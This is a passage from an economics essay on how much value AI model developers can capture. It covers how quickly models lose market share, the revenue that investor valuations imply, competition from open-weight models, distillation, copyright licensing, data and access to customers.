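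Today's competition could still give way to monopoly. Korinek and Vipra point to the online platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years hoping to be among the few survivors. So far, though, the AI market has grown faster than the rate they give for training costs. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier.

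### How fast a model loses its customers

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how long a model keeps its place in the market. They used weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every AI company and can switch models by editing one line of code. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers. Each version is a fixed set of weights, so if it loses customers, the cause must be something other than a change in the model itself.

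The researchers followed 62 frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability when released. They measured from four weeks after release, to give customers time to try the new version. The median frontier version lost half of its share of spending in the next 12 weeks and three quarters in 20 weeks. After a year it had about 4 per cent of its original share left. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 18 per cent of all spending on the marketplace but was below 1 per cent a year after launch.

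Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took 10 to 14 per cent, and price cuts on older models explained almost nothing. To get these figures, Zhang and colleagues first estimated how much the alternatives had improved each week. They used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, assuming that customers' opinion of these was steady. If such versions lost 5 per cent of their share in a week, the alternatives must have become that much more attractive. The researchers then identified which new versions had gained.

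The result holds up reasonably well. Rivals' share of the loss stays between 76 and 90 per cent when the minimum age of the versions studied is set anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53 per cent at 52 weeks, when few versions remain. If customers switch more readily between one developer's models than between developers, the developer's own newer versions account for about a third of the loss, but rivals still account for most of it.

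Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the speed of the decline. In their model, a version loses share at a rate of

θ(1 − s)g

Here θ measures how strongly customers favour more capable models, s is the version's share, and g is how fast the alternatives improve. For programming, θ is 3.03 and g is 1.04 a year, which predicts a loss of about 6 per cent a week. The measured loss was about 8 per cent. Across twelve kinds of use, the predictions were right on average. Models lost share more slowly in role-play, where they took seven months to lose half of it, and lost none in translation. A slightly better model makes a large difference in writing code but probably very little in translating a letter.

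Competition also made AI much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues found that prices fell by 71 per cent a year for models of equal capability, speed and other features. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so the decline came from new models that offered more for the money. These prices are per token, a fragment of a word. Newer models often use more tokens on a job, so the cost of finishing a job has probably fallen less.

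A model version's sales can hold up even as its market share falls. A version with 10 per cent of a market worth 100 earns 10. If it loses 91 per cent of its share while the market grows twelvefold, it has 0.9 per cent of 1,200 and earns about 11. This is roughly what happened to the versions still on sale after a year, because spending on OpenRouter grew about that fast. OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue grew more slowly. If the market had grown only that fast, a typical version's sales would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent.

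OpenRouter also attracts buyers who want to be able to switch. Its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably change models more slowly because they have to test each new one. The data also exclude people who use a model developer's own app, who may change faster because the developer usually moves them to a new model the day it comes out.

### What the developer keeps

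Developers carry data, methods, software and partly trained models from one release to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading companies, the lead shrinks by 40 to 50 per cent over the following year. That is much slower than the 96 per cent for a single version, but faster than the 20 per cent a year at which Nordhaus assumed innovators' profits decline.

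Customers can abandon a model and stay with its developer. Anthropic says its typical customer spends about nine times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80 per cent of spending on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor.

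Each version has to pay for itself quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a developer keeps 60 per cent of its sales after the cost of running the model, its annual rate of sales four weeks after release has to be 2.6 to 3.1 times the version's development cost. The $170 million training run described earlier would require sales of about $500 million a year, which a leading developer can easily reach. If the version also has to cover $2 billion of research, the developer needs sales of more than $5 billion a year.

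Most of this spending only maintains a developer's position. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three quarters of what developers spend on new versions in a year goes to replacing obsolete ones. Developers typically stop serving a version 16 months after release, but it has usually earned 88 per cent of its lifetime revenue by about 11 months, when they announce its retirement. Accounts that spread the cost evenly over a model's working life would therefore make it look more valuable than it is.

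### What investors are paying for

Investors seem to expect developers to do much better than this. Peterson asked how much OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell to justify what investors paid for their shares in early 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion and Anthropic $965 billion. The usual way to value a company is to forecast its cash and work out what that is worth today. Peterson ran the calculation backwards, solving for the sales in year ten that would produce the known price:

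P = Σ Rₜmₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g) / [(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

P is the price of the company, Rₜ is its sales in year t, and mₜ is the fraction of sales left as cash after all costs, including training new models. Investors want a return of r, and cash grows at rate g after year ten. The first part adds up the cash from the first ten years, and the second covers all later years.

In Peterson's main case, investors want a return of 15 per cent a year, the cash margin rises steadily from −10 to 25 per cent over ten years, and cash flow grows by 2 per cent a year after that. To justify its price, OpenAI would then need sales of $1.32 trillion in year ten, leaving $330 billion in cash. The cash generated after year ten would be worth 330 × 1.02 / 0.13, or about $2.6 trillion, at the end of that year. Discounted to today, that is $640 billion, three quarters of OpenAI's price.

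The table gives the yearly sales each company would need in year ten, in trillions of dollars.

| Return investors want | Final cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 1.32 | 1.47 | 2.79 |
| 15% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

If the world spends $5 trillion a year on AI software and services by 2036, the two companies would have to collect 56 per cent of it in the first row and 15 per cent in the last. Peterson chose the $5 trillion for illustration. The calculation can't show what investors believed. Some of them sell compute to the developers, so they can gain even if the shares do badly.

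The dependence on distant profits is hard to reconcile with how quickly customers leave models. Counting only half of the value after year ten raises the sales required in Peterson's main case by about 63 per cent. A developer whose lead halves in a year or so has to keep winning it back for decades. The price makes more sense if investors expect most rivals to drop out, or expect developers to find income that depends less on having the newest model.

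Developers are looking for such income, but it often depends on assets that other companies own. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, ran in its automated laboratory. The partners cut the cost of producing one protein by 40 per cent. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and the companies have not published what OpenAI receives. Consulting would not bring in enough money either. Accenture, one of the largest consulting firms, generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3 per cent of what OpenAI would need in Peterson's main case.

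Prices have risen since Peterson's starting dates. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 in November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on the first day. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Peterson also ran the calculation at higher prices, and interpolating between those results gives combined sales of roughly $4.3 trillion or $1.1 trillion for the two newer valuations. Doubling the starting sales lowers the main figures by only 2 or 3 per cent.

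Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's was $10 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that people close to the company largely blamed the disappointing reception of its latest model for the lack of growth. The OpenRouter data would lead us to expect this when a release fails to move a developer ahead.

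OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $13.5 billion. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but its operating loss was only about 4 per cent of its revenue. The rest of the net loss probably came mostly from accounting charges on its financing, as $34 billion of its 2025 loss did.

### Free models

Open-weight models, which anyone may download, limit what developers can charge. Any company can run one for customers, so hosting companies compete and the price stays close to the cost of compute. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, when it had fallen behind the leading developers. It earned its money from advertising and had no AI sales to protect.

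Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

A three-month lead should still about double a model's share. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at the same price, an improvement of one standard deviation in the capability of models on sale multiplies a model's share by about 15, and models improve by roughly one standard deviation in a year. By the time a free model catches up with a paid one, however, the paid one has typically already lost half its share to newer models.

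Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that weights have become a commodity and that training large models no longer gives a developer a lasting advantage. The first claim is too strong, because customers still pay tens of billions of dollars for closed models. But there are signs of pressure on prices. Peterson cites data from the cloud platform Vercel, where OpenAI's volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026 but the value of that volume at published prices rose by only about 15 per cent. Peterson also notes that companies could stop releasing open-weight models, especially if they catch up and have something valuable to sell.

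### Copying and theft

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a rival copy some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights. Suppose the rival collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, at $20 per million tokens. The answers cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of the experiments that produced the stronger model. The copy is imperfect, and the rival has to wait for the stronger model to come out.

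In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot easily test either account, because Chinese developers also have their own researchers and methods.

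IBM lost control of the personal computer in a similar way, when Compaq wrote its own version of IBM's BIOS. An AI developer is in a weaker position than IBM in one respect, because its customers write requests in ordinary language and can send them to another model with little change. But an AI developer can stay ahead of copies by releasing better models, whereas IBM had to defend a single standard.

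Theft would give a rival the whole model. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A thief still needs accelerators to run the model and can't easily sell access to it openly. The stolen model would lose most of its value within months, so a thief who wanted money would have to keep stealing newer ones. A government that wanted the capability for its own use would have less reason to care how old the model was.

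A developer can protect some of what it owns by keeping its methods secret, as the makers of Coca-Cola syrup do, because customers see only the model's answers. Korinek and Vipra note that most developers shared their research findings freely before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and have published less since. This makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. Developers can also hide a model's reasoning from customers, which makes distillation less useful. But developers can't stop researchers from taking what they know to another company, and newcomers often pay a premium to hire them.

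### What users gain

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked people how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a month, and the average was $98. About 82 million adults used it regularly, so the total for 2024 was 82 million × $98 × 12, or about $97 billion. Developers' US revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion. Of the combined $104 billion, users received about 93 per cent and developers 7 per cent, from which developers had to pay for compute.

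Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the surplus at $172 billion a year by early 2026. People tend to name a higher price for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so both figures may be too high. Both also leave out the gains of businesses that use AI, which could be large. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) cites OpenAI's president as saying that the company now makes most of its sales to businesses, although it has focused more on consumers than Anthropic has.

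Zhang and colleagues looked at the same question from the developer's side. A developer that improves its model takes profit from its rivals and gives customers a gain they do not pay for. The researchers estimate that the rivals' loss is about three quarters of the customers' gain. Because the loss is smaller than the gain, developers invest too little from society's point of view, even though most of their spending replaces obsolete models. This result depends on the researchers' model of how customers choose and leaves out how rivals would respond.

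Watt could keep a third of the savings from his engine because his patent let him block close substitutes. An AI customer can instead use a free model that is a few months older. If the newest model saves a company $100 after compute costs and the free one saves $90, the newest model's developer can charge at most $10 above the cost of compute.

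## Data and access to customers

A rival can match most of what a new model does within months, but it can't easily get a hospital's patient records or a place on the first screen of every iPhone. The owners of data and access to customers could therefore keep a share of the gains for longer than the owners of model weights. AI developers want four kinds of data, and the owners of each kind are in a different bargaining position.

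| Kind of data | Who controls it | Substitutes | What developers have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Authors hold the copyright, but anyone can copy the page | Plentiful | Mostly nothing |
| Licensed works | Publishers and large websites | Many for one book, few for today's news | Up to about $60 million a year in reported deals |
| Users' interactions | The company that runs the product | Paid testers, synthetic data | Free or cheap service |
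| Firms' private records | The firm | Few | Usually nothing, because business contracts rule out training on them |

### Paying authors and publishers

Developers trained their early models largely on text that anyone could read online, without asking the authors. In the United States, whether they needed permission depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying based on its purpose and how much it harms sales of the original.

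In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but not on pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. A second judge approved the settlement in July 2026, reasoning that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic settles with authors and publishers for $1.5B in landmark copyright case* (2026).

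Alsup's ruling also limits what authors can charge in future. If a developer can buy and scan a book for $30, half a million books would cost $15 million, a hundredth of the settlement. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought even the full settlement was too small to threaten Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

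Some owners have sold licences. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025), OpenAI and others signed deals with large publishers partly to avoid lawsuits. Press reports put OpenAI's deal with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, Google's with the discussion site Reddit at about $60 million a year, and Amazon's with the New York Times at $20–25 million a year. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a three-year licence worth $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher.

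Large data owners get more partly because they are harder to replace. A model trained on half a million books loses almost nothing if one author refuses to license their work, so a single author has little bargaining power. But a chatbot that answers questions about today's election needs same-day reporting, which few organisations produce.

Copyright can also keep a rival out altogether. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters refused a licence to Ross Intelligence, a start-up, which then got the material through another company and used it to train a cheaper legal search engine. Thomson Reuters sued, and Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. In September 2026 an appeals court held that copyright protected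 2,243 of the headnotes and that Ross's copying was not fair use (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Court opinions are public, so Ross could have written its own summaries, but that would have taken time and money. Thomson Reuters used its copyright much as Boulton and Watt used their patent against Hornblower.

The Thomson Reuters ruling was the first by an American appeals court on AI training, though Ross's product did not generate text. Madigan (2026) makes the argument in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The ruling seems most relevant where a chatbot does the same job as the source. For example, a chatbot can replace a visit to a newspaper's website, though it seldom replaces a particular novel.

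That is one of the issues in the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers in the litigation claim 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a ruling in November. The US government has sided with the developers on fair use. American law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each registered work infringed. If OpenAI lost on every work, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, somewhat less than its quarterly revenue. Courts may count many articles as a single work, so the total could be far lower, but a loss would also give publishers much more power to set prices.

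### Synthetic data

A developer that can't get enough human writing can train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. But in an experiment that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024, where each model trained only on the previous one's output, the models lost the rarer parts of what the first had learned, and their text eventually turned into nonsense. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing in human text and filtering out mistakes.

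Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a programming problem a thousand times and learn from the attempts that pass the tests. No such test can show whether a summary of a legal dispute is sound or what happened to a particular hospital's patients. Synthetic data is therefore a better substitute for textbooks than for private records.

### The data flywheel

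A product has a data flywheel if its users' behaviour improves it and the improvement attracts more users. A coding assistant might record which suggestions programmers accept and use the records to improve later suggestions. Unlike Bell's network, the product gets better because the company learns from its users. This effect usually weakens with size, because the company learns less from the millionth correction than from the thousandth.

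Good measurements are scarce, and the best come from web search. Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated in 2025 that giving Microsoft's search engine, Bing, access to Google's records of what people search for and click on would probably have only a small effect on Bing's market share.

Even leading models on OpenRouter soon lost most of their share to rivals, which suggests that the AI market doesn't have a strong flywheel either. This evidence is weak because OpenRouter serves software developers, and the large AI companies don't train on business customers' data by default. Consumer chatbots could have a stronger flywheel, since their users' conversations are often available for training.

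Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a version in which the customer does the learning. A company that builds an app on an established developer's model learns how to get good results from it. If that knowledge is useless with other models, the company is reluctant to switch when a rival appears. The established developer may therefore charge little at first, to encourage use, and profit later.

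Xu and colleagues use this model to show how a subsidy meant for AI users can leave them worse off. In their example, the app company earns 5 per use, and the developer can charge it either 0.8 or 2.5 per use. At first the developer charges 0.8, so the app company keeps 4.2. The government then offers to pay 0.5 of the fee. The subsidy increases use, which makes the higher fee more attractive to the developer, so it charges 2.5. The app company now pays 2 after the subsidy and keeps 3. The developer also shares less of the information that would help the company adapt the model, so the app gets worse and its users lose too.

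This happens only if the customer's learning has a certain strength. When it is weaker, the subsidy can lead the developer to share more, and both developers, the app company and its users gain, before counting the cost to taxpayers. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the developer keeps all the public money. Their model allows only two fees, so any increase must be large, and they have not measured how strong the learning is in practice.

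### Paying for access to customers

Developers can reach people through their own apps, but many people use whatever is already on their phone or in their office software. Allcott and colleagues tested how much defaults matter in search. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep using it. When they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. Most people seem to stay with Google because they have not tried anything else, rather than because switching is hard.

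The owner of a device can profit from controlling access to its customers. Google, for example, pays Apple $20 billion a year to be the default search engine. Apple needed a strong model for its assistant, Siri, and Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that it planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for one. If these figures are right, Google pays about twenty times as much for access to Apple's customers as Apple would pay for Google's model. Google funds the search payments from its advertising revenue, and AI assistants have no comparable revenue yet.

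Microsoft can put its assistant, Copilot, into Word and Excel. In January 2025 it added Copilot to its consumer Office subscriptions in the United States and raised the price by $3 a month. Competitors have to persuade the same customers to pay for a separate product.

Courts and antitrust authorities have begun to limit such advantages. In September 2025 the judge in Google's search case banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and its Gemini assistant and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He still let Google pay to be the default. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend rules that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. The data-sharing order may achieve little if Allcott and colleagues are right that Bing is held back mainly because few people have tried it.

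Cloud companies control access to many business customers, who already buy computing from them. Peterson reports that 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which took about 16 per cent of those sales, or $351 million. That is little more than half the 30 per cent that Apple took from apps, probably because businesses can also buy directly from Anthropic. The cloud companies also earn money from the compute that Anthropic uses. OpenAI has to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, but Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI in April 2026.

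Developers would like to collect such fees themselves. In 2025 OpenAI began taking a small fee when people bought goods inside ChatGPT, but it now recommends that most shops send buyers to their own checkout. Advertising looks more promising. OpenAI said in March 2026 that, in under six weeks, its advertising trial was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year.

### Who signs the audit

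Many companies sell AI for a single profession, such as accounting or law. As general-purpose assistants improve, some investors advise these companies to drop their own apps and let the assistants use their software. Hydari and Muzaffar warn in *Going Headless?* (2026) that this can give away the profitable part of the business. The company that owns the assistant could build a competing tool, send requests to another supplier, or learn from which tools customers use.

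They argue that lasting profits will go to whoever holds what they call accountability assets, such as a professional's signature, the records that justify a decision, and the official system that stores the result. In Teece's terms these are cospecialised with the AI, because each is worth more with the other. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes two questions for deciding which work a company can safely hand over: how much it costs to check the result, and whether somebody else can take responsibility for it. For example, anyone can check the total that an AI reads off an invoice, but an audit is hard to check and an accountant has to sign it.

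This explains who must be involved, but not how much they can charge. Suppose AI cuts the cost of auditing a small company from 100 to 60. Thousands of accountants can sign such an audit, so competition should push the price towards 60 and pass the saving to the client. Four firms audit most of the largest American companies, so they could keep more of the saving on those audits. Likewise, a hospital can charge an AI company less for its records if fifty similar hospitals will sell theirs. Thomson Reuters is in a stronger position because few legal databases compete with its Westlaw service. It now sells its own AI legal assistant, CoCounsel, which it has connected to Anthropic's models.

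### Have firms that use AI made more profit?

So far, few firms report large profits from AI, whatever records they hold. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. Only 37 per cent said AI had added anything to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although more firms were using it widely. About 6 per cent called the effect significant and attributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI.

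Use is much lower among businesses in general. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents who gave their organisation's size worked for one with over $1 billion in revenue. The share of large organisations using AI agents widely in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 per cent. This looks like scale bias, as with steam engines and software, but the survey doesn't show whether large firms earn more from AI.

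AI can produce savings even when profits stay flat. Eighty per cent of respondents said it made them more productive. If every firm in an industry saves the same amount, competition can force them to pass the saving to customers, leaving profits unchanged, as in the cotton mills. Firms may also still be reorganising their work. McKinsey found that the 6 per cent were more likely to have redesigned theirs. However, people who believe in a project may be inclined to credit it with profits, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work.

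Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, blames the failure of corporate AI projects on the stages between choosing a model and profiting from it, such as connecting it to company data and training staff. In Costa's example, 60 per cent of projects survive each of six stages, so about 5 per cent reach the end. That matches a 2025 finding by an MIT project that about 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. But the survival rates are illustrative, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Costa also works for HCLTech, which sells help with such projects.

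Software companies may be losing some of the gains to their customers. Thirty-two per cent of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one program or feature because it could build it with AI coding tools. The customers already had the data and the staff who knew the work. The software companies supplied mainly the code, which now costs little to write.

### Developers move into services

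AI developers are spending heavily to get closer to their customers' work. According to Peterson, Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers install its models. OpenAI set up a separate company for this work in May 2026, and its outside investors reportedly get a minimum return of 17.5 per cent. Anthropic started a services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs the same month. Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up.

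These moves suggest that developers do not expect selling access to models to be enough, which fits the argument that much of the value lies in customers and their records. The moves could also be meant to sell more model access, if customers' later use covers the cost of Anthropic's engineers. Either way, a developer does not come to own a customer's records or take over the customer's legal responsibilities by installing a system.

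Customers with enough data and engineers can also leave their AI supplier. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, stopped working with OpenAI because it needed models designed for its own machines. It now develops those models itself, so OpenAI can no longer charge for supplying them, though OpenAI could still gain from its 2024 investment in Figure.
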